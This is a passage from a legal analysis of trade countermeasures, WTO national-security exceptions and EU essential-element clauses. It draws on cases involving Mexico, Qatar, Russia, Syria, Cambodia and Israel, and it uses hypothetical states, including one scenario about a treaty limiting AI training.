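| Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and Tate & Lyle, 2007 | Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce American compliance, and the tax was disproportionate | $33.5 million |
| Corn Products, 2008 | Investors had rights of their own, and Mexico could not establish an American breach | $58.4 million |
| Cargill, 2009 | A countermeasure against the US could not excuse a wrong to an American investor | $77.3 million |

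Unlike the Appellate Body, the ADM tribunal was willing to consider the defence in full. It accepted that a valid countermeasure could excuse a breach of Chapter 11 if Mexico proved every condition under customary law. Mexico failed to meet the requirements of purpose and proportionality. The tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States without harming protected investments. Estria has a stronger case on purpose, since it announced from the start that it would lower the duty when Norvia reduced its catch.

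The Corn Products tribunal raised a more fundamental objection, that a countermeasure may damage a third party's interests but not its rights. If Estria suspends a trade agreement and a Norvian furniture maker goes bankrupt, the company normally can't complain, because only Norvia had rights under the agreement. The tribunal thought NAFTA was different because it gave investors substantive rights separate from those of their governments. Mexico could therefore excuse its conduct towards the United States and still owe the American investor damages. The ADM majority did not accept that investors had such rights, but the Cargill tribunal later did.

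Mexico would have lost in Corn Products even without this point. The defence required an earlier American breach, and the tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide whether one had occurred because the United States was not a party to the case.

According to the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, the tribunal did reject one argument against Mexico, holding that the tax could qualify as a countermeasure under NAFTA even though WTO judges had already found it unlawful under GATT. An act excused under one treaty can still breach another, so a state imposing countermeasures needs a justification for each treaty that its measure violates.

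Mexico owed about $169 million under the three awards. A sender whose trade agreement protects investors risks similar claims, particularly if it taxes goods made in foreign-owned factories on its own territory. An ordinary import duty is less likely to lead to such claims because it falls mainly on producers abroad.

### The blockade of Qatar

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar on 5 June 2017. They stopped trade and barred Qatari aircraft from their airports and airspace, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and of breaking the Riyadh agreements of 2013 and 2014, in which Gulf states had promised not to interfere in one another's affairs, support the Muslim Brotherhood or back hostile media. Later that month they presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster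 Al Jazeera.

The airspace bans appeared to violate the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Article 84 lets the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, decide disputes about the treaty that members cannot settle by negotiation. Qatar complained to the council in October 2017. It brought a second complaint against Bahrain, Egypt and the UAE under a separate agreement on overflight and stops for purposes such as refuelling.

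The four states replied that the airspace closures were countermeasures and that the real dispute concerned terrorism and the Riyadh agreements. They argued that the council, as an aviation body, had no power to decide whether Qatar had broken those other obligations. The council rejected their objection in June 2018, and they appealed to the ICJ.

The court ruled against Qatar's neighbours in two judgments on 14 July 2020. It found that the two sides disagreed about the interpretation and application of the aviation treaties, and that their wider political quarrel did not change that. It also held that a state cannot remove a case from the council's jurisdiction by pleading countermeasures. Otherwise, any respondent could avoid that jurisdiction by naming a treaty that the council does not administer. The council could consider matters outside aviation, but only to decide the aviation dispute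 before it. The court also found that Qatar had made a genuine attempt to negotiate.

An earlier case supports this approach. After India suspended overflights by Pakistani aircraft in 1971, the ICJ held that a state can't disable a treaty's dispute procedure by suspending the treaty, since the procedure may exist partly to test whether the suspension was valid.

The 2020 judgments covered only the council's power to hear the case. The court did not decide whether Qatar had broken the Riyadh agreements, whether the airspace closures met the conditions for countermeasures, or even whether they breached the aviation treaties. Egypt would have had particular difficulty relying on the Riyadh agreements, because it does not belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional group whose members made them. It would have had to rely more on Qatar's other obligations, such as those in Security Council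 resolutions against terrorism.

The ICAO council never decided these questions, because the parties settled in January 2021 and the airspace reopened. The blockade had done very little to enforce the Riyadh agreements. Qatar had not closed Al Jazeera or accepted most of the other demands. Its imports fell sharply at first, but it soon found new routes through Oman, Turkey and Iran.

Qatar also complained at the WTO, but the states that relied on countermeasures at the ICJ did not do so there. Azaria notes that Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the UAE instead invoked security exceptions, and a panel accepted Saudi Arabia's defence in part. They may have expected a countermeasure defence to fail at the WTO, or they may only have found the security exceptions easier to use.

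### Do WTO rules exclude countermeasures for outside breaches?

It is generally accepted that the DSU replaces countermeasures for breaches of WTO law itself, but the collapse of the Appellate Body has complicated this. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state that fails to cooperate in good faith with a tribunal loses its protection from countermeasures, which gives the EU an argument for retaliating against appeals into the void. The other side can reply that, under Article 55 of those rules, the WTO's special rules still apply, however badly they work.

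The harder question is whether members may use trade countermeasures in response to breaches of other treaties, such as Norvia's overfishing. Those who think the WTO agreements rule this out rely partly on the Appellate Body's 2006 reasoning. They also argue that the security exceptions already define when members may restrict trade for political reasons. In 1991, the lawyer Michael Hahn warned that unilateral trade countermeasures would endanger the stability of economic relations. GATT members had promised in 1982 to avoid restricting trade for non-economic reasons in ways that conflicted with GATT. If every treaty dispute could justify a tariff, the promises in the WTO agreements would also be worth much less to traders.

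Azaria argues that these points are not the clear evidence needed to show that members gave up a right. The DSU expressly deals with breaches of WTO agreements and contains no similar rule for other breaches. It would be surprising if more than 160 governments had given up one of their main peaceful means of enforcing all their other treaties without saying so.

The security exceptions also differ from countermeasures in purpose, since they protect the essential security of the state that uses them, while countermeasures are meant to make another state comply. If a government unlawfully seizes a foreign merchant ship or commits genocide against its own people, many states may have a legal complaint even though their own security is not at risk.

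The history is inconclusive. In 1974 West Germany restricted landings of Icelandic fish and told GATT members that its ban was a lawful countermeasure in a dispute over fishing on the high seas. Iceland answered that GATT dealt only with its own rules, and no other member took a position. When Argentina complained about the 1982 embargo, the European Community said that its measures rested on inherent rights, which the security exception merely reflected. The promise to avoid restrictions for non-economic reasons came a few months later, but Azaria points out that members later invoked it against economic coercion rather than countermeasures specifically.

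Azaria also argues that ruling out countermeasures would undermine stability, because states that can't use them will be tempted to stretch the security exceptions. Those exceptions do not require proportionality or respect for human rights, and they let the sanctioning state judge what is necessary.

The remaining objection, from the Appellate Body, is that WTO panels are not supposed to judge other treaties. Azaria replies that a panel would examine the outside breach only as a step towards deciding a WTO complaint. The ICJ judgments that allowed the ICAO Council to do much the same are probably the best support for this view. The problem that defeated Mexico in Corn Products would also be less serious at the WTO, since the state accused of the earlier breach would normally be the complainant and could defend itself.

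On the text alone, Azaria has the better argument. A government planning a penalty tariff should still expect to lose, because a panel would probably follow the 2006 ruling and refuse to examine the outside treaty. Norvia could then seek authorisation to retaliate against Estria, whether or not Norvia had broken the tuna treaty. Estria might block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, but it could do that even if it had no legal excuse for the tariff.

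Estria could avoid the problem by suspending something that WTO law does not protect, such as landing rights for Norvian airlines. It could also withdraw only a special preference. If it charged other WTO members 10 per cent on furniture but had promised Norvia 5 per cent in their trade agreement, raising Norvia's rate to 10 per cent would break only that agreement. Estria would still have to meet the ordinary conditions for a countermeasure, and the penalty would be much milder than a 30 per cent duty.

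## National security exceptions in trade agreements

Estria wouldn't need the law of countermeasures if GATT permitted its duty on Norvian furniture. The general exceptions in Article XX don't fit such a duty, so Estria would have to rely on Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a state depart from trade rules to protect its essential security interests. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain the same clause.

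Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect them, on one of three grounds:

- The action relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials they come from.
- It relates to traffic in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
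- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers action that a member takes to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security. Estria could rely on it if a binding Security Council order required it to cut trade with Norvia, but not merely because it believes Norvia threatens the peace. Because paragraph (c) lacks the words "which it considers", a panel could presumably check whether the obligation exists.

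The first two grounds in paragraph (b) apply even in peacetime, but only to particular kinds of trade. They might cover an embargo on uranium, or on computer chips bound for a military laboratory. They wouldn't cover a duty on household furniture, which Estria could justify under paragraph (b) only in an emergency.

### Russia's transit restrictions

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI before Ukraine complained about Russia in 2016. Russia had made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus instead of crossing the border between Ukraine and Russia, and had barred some goods from transit unless it gave special permission. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a measure once a member had invoked the security exception.

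In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that Russia could not decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Grammatically, "which it considers" could extend to the three grounds, but the grounds are there to limit a member's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the member could declare them satisfied. The panel also relied on the negotiations of 1947, when the American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun". By an emergency he mainly meant a situation like that of 1939 to 1941, when the United States controlled its trade before entering the war.

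The panel then applied a test with five steps:

1. Was there a war or other emergency? The panel decides this objectively. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes don't qualify unless they raise defence, military or public-order interests.
2. Did the member act during the emergency? The panel decides this too.
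3. What essential security interests are at stake? The member chooses them, but in good faith, and it can't relabel ordinary trade interests. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the member must explain them.
4. Is it plausible that the measure protects those interests? The panel asks only whether the measure is too remote from the emergency to make sense as protection.
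5. Is the measure necessary? The member decides.

The panel found that Russia met every part of the test. By December 2016, the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and many countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia had barely explained its security interests, but the panel thought they were clear enough given the fighting near the border. The restrictions on traffic across that border were plausibly connected to those interests.

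The fourth step is easy to pass. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an academic commentary on the case, calls the panel's reasoning on plausibility circular and argues that Russia's restrictions needed stricter scrutiny. Ukraine had evidence that Russia imposed the 2016 restrictions in immediate response to the EU-Ukraine trade agreement taking effect. The panel accepted this as a partial explanation but regarded Ukraine's turn towards the EU as part of the same crisis.

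The panel also held that it didn't matter who was responsible for the emergency. Russia could therefore rely on a crisis that followed its own annexation of Crimea. Either side can invoke the security exception, unlike a countermeasure, which a state can take only against another state that has broken an obligation. If Norvia's treaty violation caused a serious enough crisis, Norvia could invoke Article XXI against Estria as well.

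### Where later panels drew the line

In 2020 another panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar three years earlier. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was transmitting programmes belonging to beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi policy against dealing with Qataris prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities didn't prosecute beoutQ. Both the obstacle to suing and the failure to prosecute breached the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

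The panel accepted that national security justified denying beIN access to lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute the pirates. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Should the Magpies' wings be clipped?*, denying access was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris, while prosecuting the pirates would not have required any such contact. Vidigal and Challet (2025), in *Secondary Sanctions under General and Security Exceptions*, add that the piracy harmed rights holders from countries outside the quarrel, as Brazil and the EU had pointed out. Fujii, in *サウジアラビアによる知財保護停止事件に係るパネル報告*, a commentary for a Japanese trade ministry study group, approved of the distinction and noted that Saudi Arabia had hardly explained how tolerating piracy protected it from terrorism.

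The ruling makes it easier for a state to justify cutting all ties with a treaty violator than to justify a single, milder penalty. A state that cuts all ties can defend each measure as part of one policy, but a state that imposes only one penalty has to explain how that penalty protects its security. The test does not require the measures to be proportionate, as the rules on countermeasures do.

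The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022 because it couldn't show an emergency. In one set, China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged the duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018 under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions for national security. The same three panellists heard all four cases, as Raja (2022) reported in *Trade: US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*.

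In 2022, a WTO panel ruling on a complaint by China found that US duties on steel and aluminium exceeded American tariff bindings, and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and South Korea broke the most-favoured-nation rule. The United States had invoked the security exception, citing worldwide overcapacity in steel. The panel held that an emergency under that exception must be at least comparable to war in its impact on international relations. In statements submitted as evidence, the G7 and OECD treated overcapacity as a serious problem but proposed to address it through cooperation.

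In the other case, the United States required goods made in Hong Kong to carry the mark "China" after China imposed a national security law there in 2020. A WTO panel found in 2022 that this treated Hong Kong's products less favourably than those of other places, and that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency. The panel's standard for an emergency, quoted by Vidigal and Challet, was a situation "of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

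| Measure | Emergency? | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions (2019) | Yes, armed conflict | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia's denial of legal help to beIN (2020) | Yes, severed relations | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ (2020) | Yes, severed relations | No, too remote from the emergency |
| US steel and aluminium duties (2022) | No | No |
| US marking rule for Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | No |

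The 2022 standards sound stricter than "heightened tension or crisis", the phrase used in the Russian case, but they carry less authority. WTO members adopted the Russian report. Saudi Arabia and the United States appealed the later rulings against them when the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case, so none of those rulings became binding.

### The American claim that only the state can judge

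The United States has consistently argued that all of Article XXI(b) is self-judging, meaning that a member's decision to invoke it settles the matter. In a 2021 submission to the WTO, it said that members did not give up their sovereign right to protect their essential security when they joined. In another submission, it argued that a panel could only note that a member had invoked the exception.

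The best argument for letting a state judge for itself whether the security exception applies is the wording of Article XXI(b), which says "which it considers necessary", while the health exception in Article XX says only "necessary". In 1986 the ICJ held that it could review a security exception in a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, partly because that exception lacked GATT's "it considers" wording. But the court was not interpreting GATT, and its remark doesn't settle how much of Article XXI(b) those words govern.

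The United States also relied on past practice, including GATT members' acceptance of Ghana's invocation of the exception when Portugal joined. The panel in the Russian case surveyed decades of members' statements about the exception and found no common understanding. The drafting record is more damaging to the American case, because in 1947 the American delegation discussed wording that would have let a state decide whether its action fell within the listed grounds, and then proposed a text that let the state judge only whether its action was necessary.

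Later treaties show that governments can write a fully self-judging clause when they want one. The American trade agreements with South Korea and Peru drop Article XXI's list of grounds and add a footnote saying that if a party invokes the exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". An investment treaty between India and Belarus bars tribunals from reviewing a party's decision to invoke its security exception. Defenders of the American view can reply that these clauses only clarify what Article XXI already meant, but that is hard to square with its list of grounds, which would have no purpose if no one could apply it.

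So the panels have the better reading, but the United States has not accepted it. When it appealed the 2022 rulings in January 2023, it announced an effort to draft an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, according to the trade-law blog post *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*. Three quarters of WTO members would have to support such an interpretation.

The target of a security measure may still have a remedy even if the exception is self-judging. The American delegate said in 1947 that a member harmed by a security measure should be able to seek redress even if the measure broke no rule. Under that approach, Estria's furniture duty would be lawful, but Norvia might obtain compensation or permission to withdraw trade rights of similar value. This would be fair to Norvia's exporters but would cancel much of the penalty for overfishing.

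### Can a broken treaty be an emergency?

Whether a breach of another treaty counts as an emergency depends on the danger or the collapse in relations that it causes. The breach alone isn't enough. States break treaties often, and the panel in the Russian case said that members should expect political and economic conflicts with one another. The Hong Kong case is the nearest precedent. The United States and its G7 partners had said that China's security law conflicted with a 1984 treaty in which China promised Britain that the territory would keep a high degree of autonomy. The panel recognised serious international concern about Hong Kong but found no emergency, partly because the United States and Hong Kong had continued to trade and cooperate in many areas.

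Suppose Norvia and Estria have also joined a treaty that limits the training of AI models, and Estria raises its furniture duty in response to one of three events.

In the first case, Norvia misses the deadline for its yearly report on large data centres. Estria is entitled to complain, but nothing suggests a military threat or a crisis between the two countries. The exception would almost certainly fail at the first step, even if the treaty described reporting as essential.

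In the second case, inspectors discover a large data centre that Norvia had hidden from them. Concealment is stronger evidence of bad intent than a late report, but a panel would still ask what Norvia was using the site for and how other governments had reacted. If Norvia's army ran it and several states had broken off relations, Estria could plausibly claim heightened tension or crisis. The claim would look weak if the site belonged to a company that was avoiding fees and Estria's ministers were still negotiating a fishing deal with Norvia. Estria would also have to describe its security interests in some detail, because the situation would be far from armed conflict.

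That could be difficult if Estria knew about the site from spies. Article XXI(a) would let Estria keep their reports secret, but it would still have to persuade the panel that an emergency existed. A WTO panel let Russia describe its emergency through hypothetical facts and a reference to one of Ukraine's documents, but that conflict was already public knowledge. There may be no public record of a secret data centre.

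In the third scenario, Norvia is about to use a model trained above the limit to disable Estria's power grid. Estria would very probably prove that an emergency exists, since protecting its people from an external attack is a core security interest. The result is less certain if the danger is accidental, for example if a Norvian company loses control of a dangerous model and Norvia's government immediately asks Estria for help. The threat could be just as severe, but relations between the two governments might be excellent. A panel that looked for a breakdown in relations, as in the Hong Kong case, might find no emergency. The panel in the Russia case referred more broadly to general instability around a state, which would help Estria more.

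Even in an emergency, Estria would have to show how the furniture duty relates to it. Estria could argue that the duty would put pressure on Norvia to shut the model down, or reduce the money available to run it. This might pass the Russian panel's lenient test, especially if the duty were part of a wider cut in trade. But a panel could ask how a duty that takes months to hurt exporters would protect anyone from an attack expected next week. Blocking equipment or services that Norvia needed for the attack would be much easier to defend.

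Estria might also want to penalise third countries that kept supplying Norvia. The EU has adopted a version of this approach in its sanctions on Russia, which let it stop exporting sensitive goods to countries that systematically fail to prevent their resale to Russia. Vidigal and Challet argue that an emergency between two states doesn't automatically excuse breaches of obligations to others. Estria would have to show that blocking trade with the third country would itself protect Estria's security. That is plausible for a country re-exporting military components, but much less so for one that merely keeps buying Norvian furniture.

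### Security tariffs since 2025

Governments have invoked security grounds much more widely since the 2022 rulings. The United States doubled its Section 232 duties on steel and most aluminium to 50 per cent in June 2025, and it used the same law that year to tax imported cars and copper. In October 2025 it put a 25 per cent duty on upholstered wooden furniture. Governments have also expanded export controls, notably on advanced chips and rare earths.

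The new tariffs have also exposed a gap in the remedies. WTO rules on safeguards, which are temporary limits on a surge of imports, let affected exporters suspend concessions in return, in some cases without first winning a dispute. India notified the WTO in 2025 that it intended to do this over the American metal duties, arguing that they were in fact safeguards. The United States answered that they were security measures. The 2022 panel had held that the Safeguards Agreement did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. An exporter can therefore win the argument that there was no emergency and still have to go through the full dispute procedure, in which the United States can block the ruling by appealing.

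Garcia-Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, finds that panel rulings still shape how governments argue about security but no longer reliably end their disputes. The security rulings she cites date from 2019 to 2022. She also describes a new kind of American trade agreement, signed with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Argentina, that makes economic relations depend partly on alignment with American security priorities. These agreements are easy to leave and give outside judges little control. This form of treaty linkage relies more on American bargaining power than on shared rules.

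The December 2025 American paper on WTO reform repeated that each member must judge its own essential security. Many other governments fear that this would make trade commitments meaningless, since a state that had promised to keep a duty at 5 per cent could raise it at any time by citing security. The panel in the Russian case made the same objection when it refused to let a member's obligations depend entirely on that member's will. The United States replies that governments will protect their security whatever a panel decides, and that rulings against them only damage the WTO. The higher steel tariffs partly support this reply, but it doesn't explain why furniture needs the same protection as weapons.

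Overuse of the exception would also weaken trade as a way to enforce other treaties. In the first of the earlier repeated-game examples, a country that cheated on both the trade agreement and the environmental treaty gained 90 but lost 120. If the risk of arbitrary security tariffs cut the trade agreement's value from 20 a year to 12, without reducing the temptation to cheat, the country would lose only 88, less than it gained. The trade agreement would still hold on its own, because cheating on it alone would gain 40 and lose 48, but the threat of suspending it would no longer be enough to deter cheating on the treaty.

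## Trade agreements that can be suspended for breaches of other commitments

Estria could avoid arguing about emergencies if its trade agreement with Norvia already allowed it to respond to overfishing. An essential-element clause could allow this by naming a commitment whose breach lets the other side suspend the agreement, even if the commitment has nothing to do with trade. The European Union has put these clauses into its agreements since the early 1990s, mainly to protect human rights.

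### How the clause works

The clause normally has two parts. In the EU's association agreement with Israel, which has applied since June 2000, Article 2 makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an essential element. Article 79(2) lets either party take "appropriate measures" if it considers that the other has failed to fulfil an obligation. Estria would need the same two articles in the furniture agreement, with the tuna quota in place of human rights.

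The word "considers" leaves the first judgement to the complaining party, so Estria could act without the panel ruling it would need at the WTO. It would normally have to take its evidence to the joint council that runs the agreement and seek a settlement there, but it could skip that step in a case of special urgency. It would also have to give priority to measures that least disturb the agreement, so it might suspend the low furniture duty but keep the customs cooperation that catches forged certificates of origin.

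Vidigal (2024), in *Decentralized Enforcement of Sustainability Commitments*, gives two reasons for writing permission to suspend trade commitments into a treaty. Advance consent prevents the argument that the suspension is itself a breach, and the clause can set conditions on its use. The suspending state can also react at once, whereas a WTO complainant may lose years of trade before it can retaliate. The disadvantage is that no independent body has checked the accusation.

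WTO law limits how much the sender can withdraw. The clause probably doesn't release Estria from its separate WTO commitments to Norvia, so Estria could safely withdraw only the special 5 per cent rate, as with a countermeasure. A 30 per cent duty would still need another justification.

The law of the party imposing the suspension determines who votes on it. In the EU, the member governments decide in the Council. Suspending only the trade provisions of an association agreement requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Suspending the whole agreement requires unanimity.

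### Why the EU wanted a clause

In the 1970s, Uganda received European aid and trade preferences under the Lomé Convention, a treaty with 46 developing countries, while Idi Amin's government was killing Ugandans on a huge scale. The convention had no human rights clause. In 1977, European governments declared that their aid should not reinforce or prolong the denial of basic rights in Uganda. They withheld some of the aid but did not restrict Uganda's access to their markets.

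The European Community suspended its 1980 cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in November 1991, as war spread there. The suspension took effect at once, although the agreement required six months' notice of termination. The Community justified this by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground that international law accepts only under narrow conditions. Racke, a German company that imported wine from Kosovo, lost the agreement's reduced duty and sued. The European Court of Justice upheld the suspension in 1998, but it reviewed only whether the Council had made an obvious mistake.

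The Community could have avoided that argument with a human rights clause. In 1992 it began to name human rights as an essential element of new agreements, first in those with the Baltic states and Albania, and in 1995 it made the clause standard.

### Syria in 2011

The EU's cooperation agreement with Syria dated from 1977, so it had no clause allowing suspension for breaches of other commitments when Bashar al-Assad's forces began shooting protesters in 2011. EU governments decided that September to ban Syrian oil. The ban would have broken articles of the agreement that forbade limits on the quantity of Syrian imports, so the Council had to suspend those articles for oil.

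The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2011) justified suspending the agreement with Syria on the grounds that Syria had seriously breached peremptory norms of international law and that its conduct amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances, as in Yugoslavia. The version of 2 September dropped the second argument. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2011)543* (2011), that version relied instead on Syria's breaches of general international law and on the agreement's preamble, in which both sides had expressed a wish for friendly relations in line with the UN Charter.

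A wish in a preamble is a much weaker basis for suspension than an essential element. Suspending obligations owed to Syria because of how it treated its own people looks very much like a third-party countermeasure, although the text never used the word "countermeasure". The International Law Commission had left the question of third-party countermeasures unsettled ten years earlier.

The Council limited the suspension to oil because oil earned the regime the most money and the Council wanted to spare ordinary Syrians. EU countries were then buying over 90% of Syria's oil exports. In February 2012 the Council extended the suspension to gold, precious metals and diamonds. Syria kept its tariff concessions throughout. It could not challenge the import bans at the WTO because it was not a member.

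The suspension was supposed to last until the Syrian authorities ended their systematic violations, but they had not done so when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The EU lifted its economic sanctions in 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1087* (2026) ended the suspension on 11 May 2026, when there were no import bans left for it to support. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision terminating the partial suspension* (2026) described this step as a formality with no specific effect on trade, but a useful political signal.

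Qatar Day's *EU Agrees to Advance Association Agreement with Syria* (2026) reported that EU foreign ministers agreed in November 2026 to move ahead with an association agreement that the EU and Syria had drafted in 2008. If the agreement follows standard EU practice, it will include the clause that was missing in 2011.

### Cambodia in 2020

Cambodia exported to the EU under Everything But Arms, a scheme that gives the least developed countries duty-free and quota-free access for all goods except weapons. In 2017 its supreme court dissolved the main opposition party, and the following year the ruling party won every seat in parliament. The European Commission opened a procedure to withdraw Cambodia's trade preferences in February 2019. A year later it found serious and systematic violations of the rights to political participation, free expression and association that Cambodia had accepted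 in a UN human rights treaty.

From 12 August 2020 the EU charged ordinary duties on some clothes and shoes, all travel goods and sugar from Cambodia. These goods made up about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth around €1 billion a year. The EU's usual duty on clothing is 12 per cent.

The EU had granted Cambodia duty-free access under EU law rather than by treaty, so withdrawing it was closer to ending voluntary aid than to suspending an agreement. WTO law still requires preference schemes to treat developing countries in similar situations alike, as the Appellate Body ruled in 2004 in a case brought by India.

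The voting rule also made withdrawal easier. The Commission could adopt the measure itself unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objected, and neither did. Cambodia would have needed a large coalition of governments to keep its preferences, whereas a country with an association agreement needs only enough governments on its side to block a majority.

The withdrawal did not restore political competition. The opposition party stayed banned, and the election authorities kept its successor out of the 2023 election. The pandemic makes it hard to isolate the withdrawal's effect on Cambodia's garment trade.

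### Israel since 2025

In June 2025 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, presented a review that found "indications" that Israel would be in breach of its human rights obligations under the association agreement. Three months later, with famine in part of Gaza, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the suspension of certain trade-related provisions* (2025) stated that Israel was violating human rights and humanitarian law.

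The proposal relied on Article 79(2) and on the general law on material breach. It would suspend the agreement's provisions on free movement of goods, services, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. The Commission claimed special urgency, which would let the EU act without further consultation, but the suspension would start only thirty days after the EU notified the joint council.

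If the EU suspended its trade preferences for Israel, trade would continue at ordinary WTO tariffs, as an EU official explained in Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes suspending trade preferences for Israel* (2025). L'Orient Today put the affected Israeli exports at about €5.8 billion. The Commission estimated the extra duties at €227 million a year, about 4 per cent of the value of those exports and 1.4 per cent of the value of all EU imports from Israel in 2024. The penalty is small because the EU's ordinary tariffs on most industrial goods are low.

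The Commission could put its own bilateral support for Israel on hold without a vote, and it did so immediately, with exceptions such as support for civil society. The trade suspension needed a qualified majority and didn't get one. A ceasefire in October 2025 eased the pressure for a vote. In April 2026 Kallas said that no government had changed its position and that neither a full nor a partial suspension had enough support, according to Euronews (2026).

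Germany and Italy were the most important opponents. Together they have just under a third of the EU's population, and blocking a decision takes more than 35 per cent, so they also need the support of smaller member states. Amnesty International says that if either changed its position, there would be a majority for a partial suspension.

EU governments have also discussed restricting trade with Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. This would be a separate measure, since settlement goods don't qualify for the agreement's low tariffs. In July 2026 ambassadors found no majority for any option, as Euronews' *EU struggling to find path to sanctioning Israeli settlements* (2026) reported. They also disagreed about the voting rule. The Commission preferred unanimity, which The Irish Times' *Momentum for EU action over Israeli settlements gets bogged down* (2026) called an excuse for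 inaction, while Kallas argued that a settlement ban did not require it. The Netherlands adopted its own settlement measures, due to take effect on 22 September.

That month António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, still described agreement on trade sanctions as "difficult", according to NewsIreland.EU's *Israel sanctions 'difficult' says European Council president* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026) reported that on 12 November organisers submitted a petition for full suspension with 1,117,104 validated signatures. The Commission has until May 2027 to say what it will do, but the petition can't force the Council to vote. The delay has also weakened the legal case for skipping consultation, because it is hard to call a measure specially urgent more than a year after proposing it. The EU could avoid that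 problem by consulting Israel first.

| | Syria | Cambodia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General international law and the agreement's preamble | EU law on tariff preferences | Essential-element clause and the law on material breach |
| Trade affected | Oil, then gold, precious metals and diamonds | About €1 billion of exports a year | About €5.8 billion of exports a year |
| Decision | Council adopted it in 2011 | Commission adopted it in 2020; no objection from Council or Parliament | Proposed in September 2025; no qualified majority |
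| Outcome | Ended in 2026, after Assad's fall | Opposition party stayed banned | Not in force in November 2026 |

### The charge of selective use

Amnesty International accuses Germany and Italy of shielding Israel from meaningful consequences, and the EU's wider record supports the complaint that it picks easy targets. The EU has repeatedly invoked human rights clauses against African, Caribbean and Pacific states, usually after coups, but it has mainly cut aid and has not used a clause to withdraw trade concessions. The European Parliament approved a free trade agreement with Vietnam, where only one party is legal, on the same day in February 2020 that the Commission decided to withdraw Cambodia's trade preferences.

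The Commission has long replied that the clause exists mainly to support dialogue and permits suspension without requiring it. Germany also called for dialogue when ministers discussed Israel in April 2026. Kallas has similarly argued for engaging with Syria's new government, warning that other powers would gain influence if the EU stayed away.

This is a reasonable defence of holding back when a partner is negotiating seriously, or when a suspension would mostly hurt people who have no say in what their government does. It explains less well why Cambodia and Israel were treated differently, because the Commission concluded in both cases that violations had occurred and that a trade penalty was appropriate. The voting rules and the target's political allies explain more of the difference.

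The clause gives each party a right to act but no duty to, so selective use doesn't make any particular suspension unlawful. It does weaken deterrence, however. A government that expects the EU to act in only one in five cases would treat a penalty of €227 million a year as one of about €45 million.

### Making the Paris Agreement an essential element

The EU has since used the same technique for climate policy. Many of its trade agreements already oblige partners to implement the Paris Agreement effectively, but the penalties were weak. Bronckers and Gruni (2021), in *Retooling the Sustainability Standards in EU Free Trade Agreements*, illustrated this with Brazil and an earlier draft of the EU's agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Under the Paris Agreement, Brazil had announced that by 2030 it intended to end illegal deforestation in its Amazon region and restore 12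 million hectares of forest. Bronckers and Gruni argued that the draft would bind Brazil to make its best efforts to do this. A panel could find that Brazil had failed in that duty, but the ruling would not be binding, and the draft provided no sanctions.

In 2017, the EU's top court said that a breach of the sustainability commitments in an EU trade agreement would entitle the other party to suspend trade liberalisation under the law of treaties. Vidigal thinks the court arguably confused different legal instruments, so a government would take a risk by basing a tariff on that remark alone.

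More recent agreements expressly allow suspension. The EU–UK agreement, which has applied since 2021, makes the fight against climate change an essential element and requires each side to respect the Paris Agreement. Either side may suspend all or part of the agreement over a serious and substantial failure to meet this commitment, but it must first call a meeting of their joint council and allow 30 days for a solution. Conduct that "materially defeats" the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement always counts as such a failure. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, uses the same test and also allows trade penalties after a panel ruling. The final Mercosur agreement, signed in January 2026, requires each party to remain in the Paris Agreement in good faith.

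Leaving the Paris Agreement would be the clearest trigger for suspension. A government that stayed in but abandoned climate policy might also meet the test. Missing an emissions target by a few percentage points almost certainly would not, because the Paris Agreement doesn't clearly oblige countries to achieve their targets. Brazil could therefore restore far less forest than it promised without giving the EU a right to suspend the trade agreement. These clauses depend on a government's conduct under the treaty, whereas CBAM depends on the carbon in a country's exports.

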